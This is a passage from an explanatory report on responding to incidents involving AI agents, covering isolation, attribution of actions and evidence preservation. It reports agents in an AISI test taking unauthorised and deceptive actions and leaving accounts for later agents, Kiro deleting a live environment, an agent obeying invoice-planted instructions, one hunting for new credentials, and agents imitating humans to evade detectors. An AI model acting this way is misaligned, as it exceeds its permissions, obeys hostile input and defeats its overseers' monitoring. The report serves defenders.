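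Blocking an agent's network traffic is more thorough than revoking its credentials, because it works even when the responder doesn't know which keys the agent has. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the block also separates the harness from the model, so the agent can't choose any further steps. The Vanguard USA reports that NIST, NSA and CISA, in their October practices, ask operators to send agents' traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. The responder can then block the traffic in one place. But a company can't block the network of an agent that runs on a supplier's machines, and may only be able to revoke its credentials.

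When an agent uses a person's login, suspending her account is the usual way to isolate the agent and the hardest to approve. The suspension locks her out just when responders want to ask her what she told the agent to do. If she is the finance director and it is the last day of the quarter, the responder may well spend half an hour looking for someone senior enough to approve it. Giving the agent a delegated token avoids this problem, provided that revoking the token also invalidates any others the agent obtained with it.

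Stopping the agent doesn't cancel actions it has already scheduled or queued, such as an email or a payment. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) therefore calls for a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels its queued actions.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves stole the OAuth tokens of Drift, Salesloft's AI sales chat agent. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and customer records, so the tokens let the thieves make requests to Salesforce as Drift. According to Kovalsky, they took data from more than 700 organisations and then searched it for more credentials.

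The tokens gave anyone who held them all the access that Drift used for its own work, and customers had rarely reviewed that access. Drift's model was not involved in the theft.

Google's threat researchers dated the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. They could do this centrally, so 700 customers didn't each have to find and cancel a token. Employees could still sign in to Salesforce under their own names. These are benefits that supporters of separate identities promise. But every customer lost the connection to Drift, including those whose data nobody had touched.

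The quick final step made little difference to the outcome, though, because the thieves had already had well over a week. Cancelling Drift's tokens also did not revoke the passwords and keys in the stolen data. Responders could use Drift's identity to find which tokens to cancel, but not to find these other credentials, so each affected organisation had to search its own records for them and revoke them wherever they came from.

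### The British test incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, isolated its agents much faster in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, some involving deception. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and it credits alert people outside the institute with stopping the most serious attempt.

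On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They ended every run, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models, all within an hour of the alert.

Credentials play no part in AISI's description of that hour. AISI stopped the agents by stopping the machines they ran on, which it could do because it owned the machines. The decision was also easier than most because ending a test delays some research, whereas Salesforce customers lost a working product and the company in the worked example would lose its billing system. AISI's response is good evidence that a prepared team can isolate agents quickly, but it doesn't show whether separate identities would have helped.

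One agent had left accounts and other material on GitHub, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents had found and used them. Even a complete shutdown on AISI's own machines didn't remove any of this, so AISI worked with GitHub to clean it up. A responder's list of credentials should therefore include any that the agent created for itself on other companies' services.

The hour also excludes the time before anyone noticed. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, up to three days before the alert, and AISI says its monitoring wasn't designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Goli contrasts AISI's response with an incident in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into non-public government files on 18 June and the responsible agency, Services Australia, heard about it on 10 September. The comparison somewhat favours AISI, since it sets the time from alert to containment against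 the 84 days from intrusion to notification. But it suggests that many organisations could gain more from noticing sooner than from saving ten minutes on revocation.

### Who is allowed to stop it

Once someone has noticed a compromise, the delay is often organisational. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, an article about attackers who use AI agents to break into networks, quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. He said that an alert can arrive in seconds but "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour". The article also reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, after a briefing with more than 800 heads of security, listed approval chains that need human sign-off among the hardest gaps for defenders to close.

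CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency dated 30 November, advises organisations to designate in advance the users authorised to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. The alert is about attackers' agents, but the advice also applies to an organisation's own, because a responder facing a misbehaving AI sales assistant needs to know, without phoning anyone, whether she may turn it off.

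A company could write a short rule that lets the responder on duty disable any sales assistant at once but requires her to tell its owner within 15 minutes. She would need the agreement of the finance manager on call to disable the payments agent, but could go ahead if neither the manager nor a named deputy answered within ten minutes.

Saul proposes working out such rules by asking what each AI component does for the business, how it could be contained, what losses each option would cause and who can accept them. He has seen customers improvise instead, and says this can do more damage than the attacker. For instance, isolating a database that several products use can take them all down. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) is similarly concerned that organisations will suspend whole systems unnecessarily if they can't see how far an incident has spread.

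In the worked example, a separate identity saves 68 minutes, 40 of them because the decision to shut down the agent is faster. A manager can approve a shutdown in advance if she knows it will stop one assistant for one team, but she is much less likely to do so for an account that also runs billing. This part of the saving disappears if the agent is essential, because switching off the only agent that processes payments is a hard decision whatever account it uses.

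### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

A company can let software stop the agent without waiting for a person to decide. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. MeriTalk also cites research by Elastic, a company that sells security software, in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, the same time as the fastest isolation in the worked example.

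Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that, under the October practices, operators should stop the agent automatically and suspend similar agents too if the incident is serious enough. They should then disable the passwords and keys that the agent could have used.

Because serious incidents are rare, even an accurate monitor will mostly stop agents that have done nothing wrong. Suppose a company's agents complete 2,000 runs a day, and one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong. Its monitor catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones. Over five days, the company can expect one bad run, which the monitor will probably catch, and about 50 false alarms. If each false alarm halts a customer's order, staff will soon look for a way to switch the monitor off.

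Real incident rates vary too much for one setting to suit everyone. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, under unusually permissive conditions, while Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. An outsider who learns what triggers the monitor could set it off on purpose, for instance by emailing suspicious text to a company's ordering agent every morning. An automatic stop can also destroy evidence held in the machine's memory.

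A sensible compromise is to match the automatic response to the harm a mistake would do. Software could hold a deletion or a large payment until someone reviews it, which causes a delay of a few minutes if the alarm is false. It could cut an agent off completely when the agent tries a canary password, since false alarms should be rare in that case. For vaguer signs, such as an unusual number of searches, it could alert a person who already has the authority to act. Separate identities make all of these responses less disruptive, because a mistaken shutdown then interrupts only one agent.

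### How strong the evidence is

None of these sources reports a controlled test of whether responders isolate the same agent faster under its own identity than under a shared account. Comparing the incidents can't answer the question either, because Drift and the AISI agents differed in who ran them, what a shutdown would disrupt and how long the activity went unnoticed. ExecutiveGov describes two CISA security tests in which one organisation detected and isolated the initial intrusion, while the other never flagged the testers as they moved through its network. The tests show how much organisations differ, but CISA wasn't testing how they set up their identities.

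The claim that separate identities speed up isolation therefore rests mainly on reasoning about the steps. That reasoning supports the claim well for deciding and listing, but only weakly for the wait afterwards, because the wait depends on the tokens and the services that accept them.

An organisation can measure its own isolation times with a drill. It could have a test agent make one harmless request every second, such as reading a dummy file, and then raise an alert without telling the team on duty beforehand. The team notes when it makes the decision, completes the list and revokes the last credential. The time of the last successful request shows when the agent actually lost access. Repeating the drill with the agent on a shared test account would give the organisation the missing comparison, at least for its own systems.

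## Can a person's actions and an agent's be told apart afterwards?

Once responders have stopped an agent, they have to work out what it did. If it worked under an employee's login, the audit trail mixes its actions with hers, and responders need other records to separate them. An intruder may also have used that login.

### A worked trail

Suppose Dana works in a company's accounts department. An agent on her laptop can run commands and use her signed-in browser. The same software runs every night on a company server, where it files invoices using a token Dana created in January. One Tuesday a supplier complains that a payment hasn't arrived, and a responder collects the day's log entries from the company's services. Every entry has Dana's name on it.

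| Entry | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00 | Read 212 invoices |
| 2 | 09:03 | Emailed a supplier |
| 3 | 09:41 | Deleted 38 old drafts |
| 4 | 09:44 | Deleted a folder of quotes |
| 5 | 10:20 | Changed a supplier's bank details |
| 6 | 10:26 | Approved a payment of £18,400 to that supplier |
| 7 | 11:15 | Downloaded the customer list |
| 8 | 11:52 | Set up a rule forwarding Dana's mail to an outside address |
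| 9 | 15:30 | Shared a spreadsheet with an outside address |

The responder starts by asking who or what sent each command. She adds one kind of record at a time.

| Record added | Entries it settles | Entries still open |
|---|---|---|
| **Client identifier** | 1 (the nightly job) | 2 to 9 |
| **Device** | 2 (Dana, on her phone) and 7 (someone on an unknown computer) | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 |
| **Process tree** | 3 (the agent) and 4 (Dana) | 5, 6, 8, 9 |
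| **Timing** | None | 5, 6, 8, 9 |
| **Harness log** | 5 (the agent) | 6, 8, 9 |
| **Approval events** | 6 (Dana) | 8, 9 |

The client identifier shows which program made the request. The nightly job has its own identifier, so entry 1 is easy to attribute. Entry 2 came from a mail app that Dana has on both her phone and her laptop. Entries 3 and 4 came from the same command-line tool, and the rest came from a browser. Dana and the agent both use the tool and the browser, so the identifier doesn't distinguish her actions from the agent's in those entries.

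According to the device records, entry 2 came from Dana's phone, where the agent isn't installed. Entry 7 came from a computer that the company has never seen and that Dana says isn't hers. Somebody has probably copied the cookie that keeps her browser signed in. The entries that are still unresolved all came from her laptop.

A process tree records which program on a computer started which. The agent's harness started the tool that sent entry 3, while a terminal window Dana had opened started the one that sent entry 4. The tree doesn't show whether Dana or the agent was directing the browser, because both use the same program.

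Process trees can explain some alarming alerts. The security company Sophos found that AI agents were triggering its rules for detecting credential theft. In one example, a browsing add-on used PowerShell, a Windows command tool, to decrypt sensitive browser data, as a thief would. The process tree showed that the command originated from Claude Code.

A process tree can also lead to the wrong agent. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used an AI coding agent to test their program for finding unapproved agents on Windows computers. In an early run, the program attributed a tool server to the coding agent when it belonged to one of the test agents. The tree was accurate, because the coding agent had started the chain of programs that led to the server, but it didn't show which agent the server belonged to.

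Timing is only a hint about who acted. In entry 5, the bank-details form was submitted two seconds after it was opened, which suggests the agent did it, though a browser can fill in a saved form just as quickly. Entries 6, 8 and 9 each took between 20 and 50 seconds, which is normal for Dana and possible for the agent.

The harness log contains a tool call at 10:20 with the new bank details, so the agent sent entry 5. It contains no call that matches entry 6 or entry 8, so the agent probably sent neither. But the laptop restarted at 15:20 and the harness recorded nothing until 16:00, so it is unclear whether the agent sent entry 9.

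Many companies wouldn't have this log. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company gave hundreds of its developers a coding agent and then realised that it had no record of what the agent did. It wrote a 280-line script that records each tool call, and has since collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. A script like this records only the calls made after it is installed, so adding one after an incident won't show what the agent did during it.

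Dana confirmed entry 6 on her phone when the payment system prompted her. The mail system doesn't require approval before it forwards mail, so entry 8 may be the work of Dana or of an intruder controlling her browser. Entry 9 could have come from Dana, the agent or the intruder.

The responder can still ask Dana about both entries, search her laptop for remote-control software, and compare the outside addresses. If the spreadsheet went to the address that now receives Dana's mail, the same person was probably responsible for both entries.

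### Who sent it, who decided and who is answerable

Once the responder knows that the agent sent entry 5, they still have to find out who decided to change the bank details. The harness log shows that the agent had just read an emailed invoice containing a new account number and an instruction to update the supplier's record. Whoever wrote the invoice therefore decided on the change, even though the agent sent the command.

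Who is answerable is a separate question that no log can settle. Dana was using the agent, a manager let it edit supplier records, and someone in IT chose which changes would need approval. The company has to decide which of them must explain the loss and put it right, ideally under a policy it wrote before the incident.

Entry 6 shows why it helps to keep these questions apart. Dana decided to send the payment and sent it herself, but she relied on bank details that the agent had changed six minutes earlier. A responder who looked only for the agent's own actions would miss Dana's payment, which cost the company £18,400.

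**People sometimes approve changes without reading them.** The harness prompted Dana to approve the change in entry 5, and she clicked "approve" about a second later, which is too soon to have compared the two account numbers. The prompt may not have shown them at all, only the question "Update supplier record?"

Approval events are more useful if the harness also stores the exact text on the screen, when it appeared, and when Dana answered. A very quick answer is good evidence that she didn't read the prompt. Long delays are only weak evidence that she read it, since she may have been away from her desk. If she approved sixty prompts that morning, each within two seconds, the company should probably review how many prompts it sends before it reviews her conduct.

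Dana set up the nightly job behind entry 1, but someone may have changed its instructions since, so the responder needs the job's change history as well as its owner's name. If a colleague edited the instructions last Thursday, Tuesday's run may have carried out his decision, even though it used Dana's token.

**An intruder on the same login.** The thief who copied Dana's cookie could act as Dana, as in entry 7. An intruder who controls her laptop could also type a request into the agent's chat window. The harness would store it as a user message, and the tool calls that followed would match the services' logs. Even a complete run record would then show Dana as the person who gave the order. For any harmful request, the responder should check which device and session the message came from, and whether Dana was at work at the time.

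### Why a slow action may still be the agent's

When better records are missing, attributing quick actions to the agent and slow ones to the person can produce many errors if the agent took most of the actions. Even if only a small proportion of the agent's actions were slow, that could be a large number, and all of them would be wrongly attributed to the person.

Agents may well account for most of the activity on some computers. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) reports that Phantom Labs, BeyondTrust's research team, counted about 1.28 million commands from about 132,000 prompts on customers' computers. If each prompt counts as one human action, the agents account for about 91% of the combined total.

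That is a rough guide at best, and it comes from a company that sells products to control this kind of access. Trent notes that the agents requested these commands but didn't necessarily run them all. People also do things on their computers besides writing prompts. But he adds that the operating system and older security tools record most of these actions under the user's identity, so the logs from such a computer could contain far more of the agent's work than the person's.

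In a hypothetical trail of 1,000 actions, the agent makes 90% and a person makes the rest. If 95% of the agent's actions were fast and 95% of the person's were slow, speed would be an unusually good clue to who took each action.

| | Fast | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| **Person** | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| **Total** | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The probability that a slow action is the person's is the share of actions that are both human and slow, divided by the share that are slow:

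```
(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05)
  = 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045)
  = about 68%
```

Judging by speed gives the right answer for 95% of the employee's actions and 95% of the agent's. Even so, an investigator who attributed every slow deletion to the employee would be wrong about nearly a third of them, because the agent made those.

The result depends heavily on the agent's share of the actions. If the agent and the person each made half of them, there would be a 95% chance that a slow action was the person's. A company therefore can't apply an accuracy figure from someone else's test to its own logs without estimating its agents' share of the activity.

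Speed is more reliable for identifying the agent's actions. In the same trail, more than 99% of fast actions are the agent's. But the other five are the person's, and if she was trying to hide something, one of them may be the action under investigation.

A second clue can help. If it were as accurate as speed and independent of it, an action that looked human on both counts would be the person's about 98% of the time. But clues about behaviour are rarely independent. When an agent waits for its user to approve a step, its next action is slow and comes straight after a human click. The wait for approval therefore makes both clues wrongly suggest that the person acted.

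Investigators of real attacks have had the same difficulty. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy server set up to attract attackers. The researchers planted instructions in the server's replies that they expected only an AI agent to obey, and measured how quickly each visitor responded. The server recorded more than eight million interactions in three months, but only a handful of sessions appeared to come from AI agents.

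One of those visitors obeyed the planted instructions and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, so both clues suggested an agent. Another also obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands. The researchers thought the second was probably a person who happened to follow the instructions, but they couldn't rule out a slow agent.

### Measured tests of behavioural detection

Canale and Soulis explain why the structure of a program's behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent. They argue that any agent can have a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that does the same things but connects to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that uses only which programs start which, and whether they connect to the internet, can't tell the two apart.

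One test ran 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads five times on a single Windows computer. Three of the harmless workloads were twins of agents, made by pointing the agents' own scripts at services such as a software library. Two simple rules flagged programs that held a secure web connection and had also started a command shell. Both rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation.

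The researchers' own detector also checks whether the program is connected to a known AI service. Running with ordinary user rights, it flagged none of the nine harmless workloads and found every agent in at least three of the five runs. The researchers had corrected the detector after an earlier version flagged one of those workloads, so that workload was no longer a fair test.

Its weaknesses matter more for an investigation that starts days later. When an agent connected only occasionally, the detector found it in 15 of 40 random scans. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds, and another that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. Some AI providers share network addresses with unrelated services. The detector could recognise connections to those providers for only one to five minutes, until the computer discarded its record of the name it had looked up. The responder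 in Dana's case couldn't recover that record unless something had saved it at the time.

The test was small and its agents were artificial. It also measured whether an agent was running, which is easier to determine than whether the agent or its user sent a particular command. An agent was running on Dana's laptop all day, so detecting it would not have shown which commands were hers.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating people from agents. The study used recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), simulated data for ordinary bots, and 1,025 sessions in which Claude carried out ten kinds of web task in a real browser.

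The researchers first trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, as many commercial systems do. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth classified every agent session as a bot, but the researchers considered its success brittle because it relied on features that weren't specific to agents. When they added "agent" as a third category and trained the detectors on examples, all four caught every agent session.

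The agents then tried to pass as people. Some imitated human delays and curved cursor movements, and in 524 sessions they replayed the movements of real people. The researchers report that the detectors still caught the agents in all 22,990 predictions, but this total counts the same 2,299 sessions ten times, and 1,025 of those sessions also supplied the training examples.

Measuring how often the mouse moved and how much the length of clicks varied was enough to find every agent. Both differences came from Playwright, the software that the agents used to control the browser. It produces clicks without the stream of small movements that comes from a physical mouse, and its clicks hardly vary in length. Detection did not require measuring the agents' pauses for thought, which the researchers had expected to reveal them.

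So the detectors were recognising a way of controlling a browser. They would probably miss an agent that sends its clicks through the operating system, as some already do, though the researchers didn't test one. They could also mistake a person running an ordinary Playwright script for an agent.

This method would be hard to use on a trail like Dana's for two other reasons. A website has to collect mouse movements while the visitor is there, and ordinary audit logs don't contain them. Each session in the study also had a single actor, whereas Dana and her agent take turns in the same browser. The results are strong evidence that a website can spot one common kind of agent as it arrives, but much weaker evidence that an investigator can later separate a person's actions from an agent's in a shared session.

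*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to tell web agents apart, gives another reason for caution. An agent's traffic depends on both its software and what its user asked for, so the same agent may behave quite differently for two people. A profile of how Dana's agent usually behaves could fail when she gives it an unusual task.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The difficulty of telling people's work from agents' became a subject of public argument in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which the company calls GTG-1002, that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort.

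Anthropic says it based this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, the group's software made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than people can type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen data itself instead of explaining it to a person.

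Speed is good evidence here, because nobody types several requests a second for long. Anthropic's announcement originally gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second", but Anthropic corrected this the day after publication.

The percentage is harder to support because it depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time was therefore between about 1% and 14%, and the human share of requests would be tiny. But people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, including whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it. The campaign was a human operation if measured by those decisions. The report doesn't explain how Anthropic combined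 such measures into one figure.

Anthropic could also see only what happened in Claude. If the attackers spent days planning elsewhere, or finished a break-in by hand with other tools, that work wouldn't appear in its records, and the estimate would put the human share too low.

Critics mostly complained about missing evidence. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Other organisations need these technical traces, such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers, to search their own logs for attacks by the same group. The technology news site The Stack quoted a security specialist who asked how a response team was supposed to identify an AI agent in its network, which the report doesn't explain.

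Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, was less worried about the practical effect. In comments reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he said that existing detection methods would probably work, since the attackers used open-source tools. Those methods may help a victim notice the intrusion, but the victim still wouldn't know whether a person or an agent was using the tools.

Academics disagreed about how independent the AI had been. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called the operation "a hybrid model" under human direction and doubted the 90% figure. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but accepted that the AI had largely run them. These views are compatible if Wilkes means that the AI sent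 most of the commands and Mitrokotsa means that people made the decisions.

The security company Volexity was more cautious about a different group of attackers. According to The Stack, Volexity had "a high degree of confidence" that the group used language models, but said that no single piece of evidence could prove it. It based this conclusion on the combination of a fast pace, varied campaigns and some decisions that made no sense. It didn't estimate what percentage of the work AI did, which seems wise given the evidence.

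### The dispute over Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services the previous December. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, and the outage that followed lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China.

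Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that the misconfigured role could have led to the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It called the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false".

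Amazon described the involvement of AI tools as a coincidence, which doesn't deny that Kiro was involved. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same mistake, but said that an AI agent had made this one.

The newspaper's sources and Amazon seem to be answering different questions. The sources identify what decided to delete the environment and sent the command, while Amazon describes which control should have prevented the deletion and, by implication, who is answerable. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. The agent may have made a bad choice while using permissions that the employee should never have had.

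Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Amazon's statement doesn't include a run record or any log entries. A run record could show what the engineers asked Kiro to do, whether it proposed the deletion first and whether anyone approved. Without one, outsiders have to rely on conflicting accounts from unnamed sources and from a company defending its own product.

Public databases can make such an account look more certain than it is. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI incidents, attributes the outage to a malfunction of Kiro. It mentions Amazon's explanation, but its AI-generated summary also reports at least two outages, while Amazon denies that there was more than one. Anyone who counts AI incidents from such a catalogue will count this one as an agent failure, although its cause is still disputed.

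### What a wrong attribution costs

If Dana's company decides that she changed the bank details herself, it may discipline or dismiss her for helping a fraudster. It will also have no reason to look for the invoice that contained the instruction, so the fraud can happen again if a colleague's agent has received the same invoice.

Blaming the agent for everything could be worse. Suppose the company finds the tool call behind entry 5, concludes that the agent went wrong, assumes it caused the other entries too, switches it off and closes the case. The person who downloaded the customer list at 11:15 still has a working cookie, and Dana's mail is still going to an outside address.

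A company can also fix the wrong control even when it has correctly identified what happened. If it decides that Dana was careless about entry 5, it will probably send her on a training course. A better fix might be to show both account numbers in the approval prompt, or to stop agents from changing bank details at all. After the Kiro outage, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. This makes sense if the employee's permissions were the main fault. But if the agent tends to delete things when a smaller change would do, it could do so again wherever its permissions allow.

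The responder needs less proof for actions that are easier to undo. She doesn't know who created the forwarding rule in entry 8, but she should remove it and end all of Dana's sessions immediately. Dana would lose a few minutes if she had made the rule for an innocent reason, while waiting for certainty could seriously harm the company if an intruder had made it. Disciplining Dana is harder to undo, so the company should require much better evidence than a slow action under her name.

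The incident report should list entries 8 and 9 as unresolved and say what evidence would settle them. That evidence may turn up later, for instance if the outside address appears in another case. The company could also give the agent a delegated token so that future entries identify it, provided that the services record both the agent's name and the person's. The log alone would then be enough to settle entries like 3 and 5, but not entry 8, because an intruder in Dana's browser would still be logged as Dana.

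## Should responders stop the agent first or preserve its state first?

Some of the evidence that would explain a trail like Dana's exists only while the agent is running, and shutting the agent down can destroy it. But if a responder leaves the agent running while she copies the evidence, the agent may do more damage.

Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a discussion exercise for response teams, addresses this problem. A fictional company, Ferncliff Bookings, sells reservation software to hotels and hostels. Its agent, Harbor, reads support tickets and makes small changes, such as correcting a guest's name. One morning, Harbor's credential is used to read and edit the records of customers not mentioned in the ticket. The team has to act before it knows whether the agent has malfunctioned, an outsider has its credential, or a customer has typed hostile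 instructions into a ticket.

### What a shutdown can destroy

A responder can lose state held in the harness and on the machine it runs on, which may include the current conversation, the results of unfinished tool calls, temporary files and the list of running sub-agents. If Harbor runs in a container, its files may disappear with the container. The logs of the services Harbor used will survive.

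An engineer trying to help can accidentally lose the same evidence. Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* warns that restarting the agent, updating its model or clearing its context destroys evidence, and these are the first things many people would try with faulty software.

An abrupt shutdown loses little if the harness already sends every entry to a separate store. A company with good run records can therefore stop an agent more abruptly than one without them.

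### The case for each order

Suppose Harbor is changing four records a minute and a responder needs 15 minutes to copy its state. If she copies first, Harbor can change another 60 records, and some hotel guests may arrive to find their bookings gone. Microsoft tells its responders to prioritize containment over investigation, but to run both in parallel. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also advises responders to stop ongoing harm first, but with steps they can reverse.

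The argument for copying first is that after a hasty shutdown, responders may be unable to work out what went wrong. ARMO, which sells cloud security software, lists six kinds of evidence to preserve before containment and points out that a disk copy alone can't show whether someone broke into the agent, manipulated it or fed it poisoned context. If Ferncliff never finds the hostile ticket, Harbor may read it again after the restart.

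The two sides often mean different things by stopping. If the responder disables Harbor's key, Harbor can't edit any more records, but its memory is untouched. If she kills the process, she loses the memory, and a thief who has the key can carry on from another computer. In most incidents, she should first remove the agent's access, then copy its state, and only then kill the process.

### The compromise, step by step

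1. Revoke the agent's credentials at the services that accept them. For Harbor, this means disabling its key to Ferncliff's internal API.
2. Block the machine's network traffic from outside the machine, in case the agent has other credentials, but leave one route open for the responders.
3. Pause the process without ending it. Responders can usually freeze a virtual machine or a container with its working memory intact.
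4. Copy the working memory, temporary files, conversation, stored memory, configuration, exact model version and queue of waiting jobs. The copies should go somewhere the agent can't reach, with a hash fingerprint of each one.
5. Terminate the process, then look for scheduled tasks and sub-agents that could continue its work.

An early draft of a playbook by AI Investigations describes a "kill-or-preserve ladder", in which each step stops more of the agent's activity but destroys more evidence. Responders should go only as far as they need to stop the harm.

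Responders shouldn't wait long between revoking the credentials and pausing the process. An agent that loses its key may search for another, and the PocketOS agent found one in an unrelated file. The harness may also keep retrying the failed calls until the conversation gets too long, then replace the older messages, possibly including the hostile ticket, with a summary.

Not everything needs copying in the first half hour. An eight-stage response programme from SC Media calls for six items:

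- the prompt and context
- the agent's tools
- its actions
- the authority it held
- its outputs and where they went
- its configuration

Other systems hold most records of the agent's authority and outputs, and will still have them after the shutdown. The agent's context may exist only in the paused process, so the responder should copy it before anything else.

Some losses outside the agent are even more urgent. AI Investigations advises responders to check whether the damage is becoming harder to reverse, such as when a deleted-items folder is about to empty or a payment is about to clear. If Harbor has just sent a refund to a stranger, one person should call the bank while another copies the memory.

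### When the compromise fails

Sometimes there isn't time to preserve an agent's state before stopping it. If an agent is deleting backups and the responder can only stop it by switching off the machine, they should do so. Roval AI's rule is to kill the agent only when letting it run would do more harm than losing the evidence. Nobody can calculate that in the middle of an incident, so a company should decide in advance which agents are dangerous enough to kill at once.

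A customer can't pause a process on a vendor's computers. As Parnes points out, the vendor of a hosted agent holds the record of its run, while the customer holds the audit logs of its own identity, cloud and data systems. The customer can still revoke the agent's access to those systems. It should then export whatever conversations it can see and ask the vendor in writing to preserve the rest. It shouldn't delete the agent from its dashboard or close the account until it has the copies, since either could trigger the vendor's routine data deletion. The contract should say how quickly the vendor must respond, because a vendor that deletes run records after 30 days could easily do so before its lawyers answer the request.

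Shared memory causes a different problem. If Harbor and a billing agent keep notes in the same vector store (a database that agents search by meaning), pausing Harbor doesn't stop the billing agent from reading a note that an attacker planted through Harbor. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) recommends making the vector store read-only. That prevents new poisoning and preserves the evidence, but other agents can still read the notes already there, so responders also have to hide the suspect notes or pause every agent that uses the store. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consultancy, would suspend communication between agents until responders know how far the poisoning has spread.

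In other cases, responders have nothing left to preserve. An agent that ran for eight seconds may have finished before the alert. Amazon Web Services (2026) says its customers often lack logs of prompts, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions.

### What CoSAI and SC Media prescribe

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project that publishes security guidance, gives inconsistent advice on the order of steps in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The main checklist calls for "forensic copies before containment". For agents, containment means disabling tools, tightening authorisation and checking that the agent has only the permissions it needs. For a model with memory, the checklist includes resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which would destroy the best evidence of a planted instruction unless someone had already copied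 it.

In CoSAI's sample playbooks, responders contain the threat first. For poisoned memory, they suspend access to the affected memory and isolate the session from users. They then send the security team a snapshot and the logs, and analyse the suspect entries before deleting or relabelling them. This is safer than the checklist because the agent can't use the poisoned memory while responders study it. A company adopting the framework should probably follow the playbook's order and reset the memory only during the repair.

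SC Media puts more investigation at the start. Its first four stages are to detect the event, identify the agent and whoever delegated authority to it, reconstruct its actions, and assess the impact. A team that followed these stages strictly in order would finish reconstructing Harbor's edits before stopping them.

| Guidance | Order of steps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's checklist | Copy the evidence, then contain | The agent acts while responders copy |
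| CoSAI's playbook for poisoned memory | Isolate, send a snapshot, analyse, clean | Other agents may already have read the memory |
| SC Media's first four stages | Detect, identify, reconstruct, assess | The investigation delays the shutdown |
| AI Investigations' ladder | Revoke, disconnect, suspend and copy, kill | The agent may have a credential nobody listed |

SC Media reasonably wants identification early, because teams that don't trace the delegation may constrain the wrong identity, such as a sub-agent whose parent can simply start another. It suggests testing whether the company can trace the authority behind any agent credential in use back to a person within two minutes. If it can, tracing first hardly delays containment. Otherwise, the responder should disable the credential doing the damage and trace the rest of the chain afterwards.

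### Whether the cause must be known first

The Ferncliff team can disable Harbor's credential before finding out why it is editing the wrong records. Disabling it stops the edits in all three cases, although each cause needs a different repair.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Why disabling the key helps | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stolen credential** | Requests that match no tool call in Harbor's run record | The thief can't use it either | Find the leak, issue a new key and make it expire |
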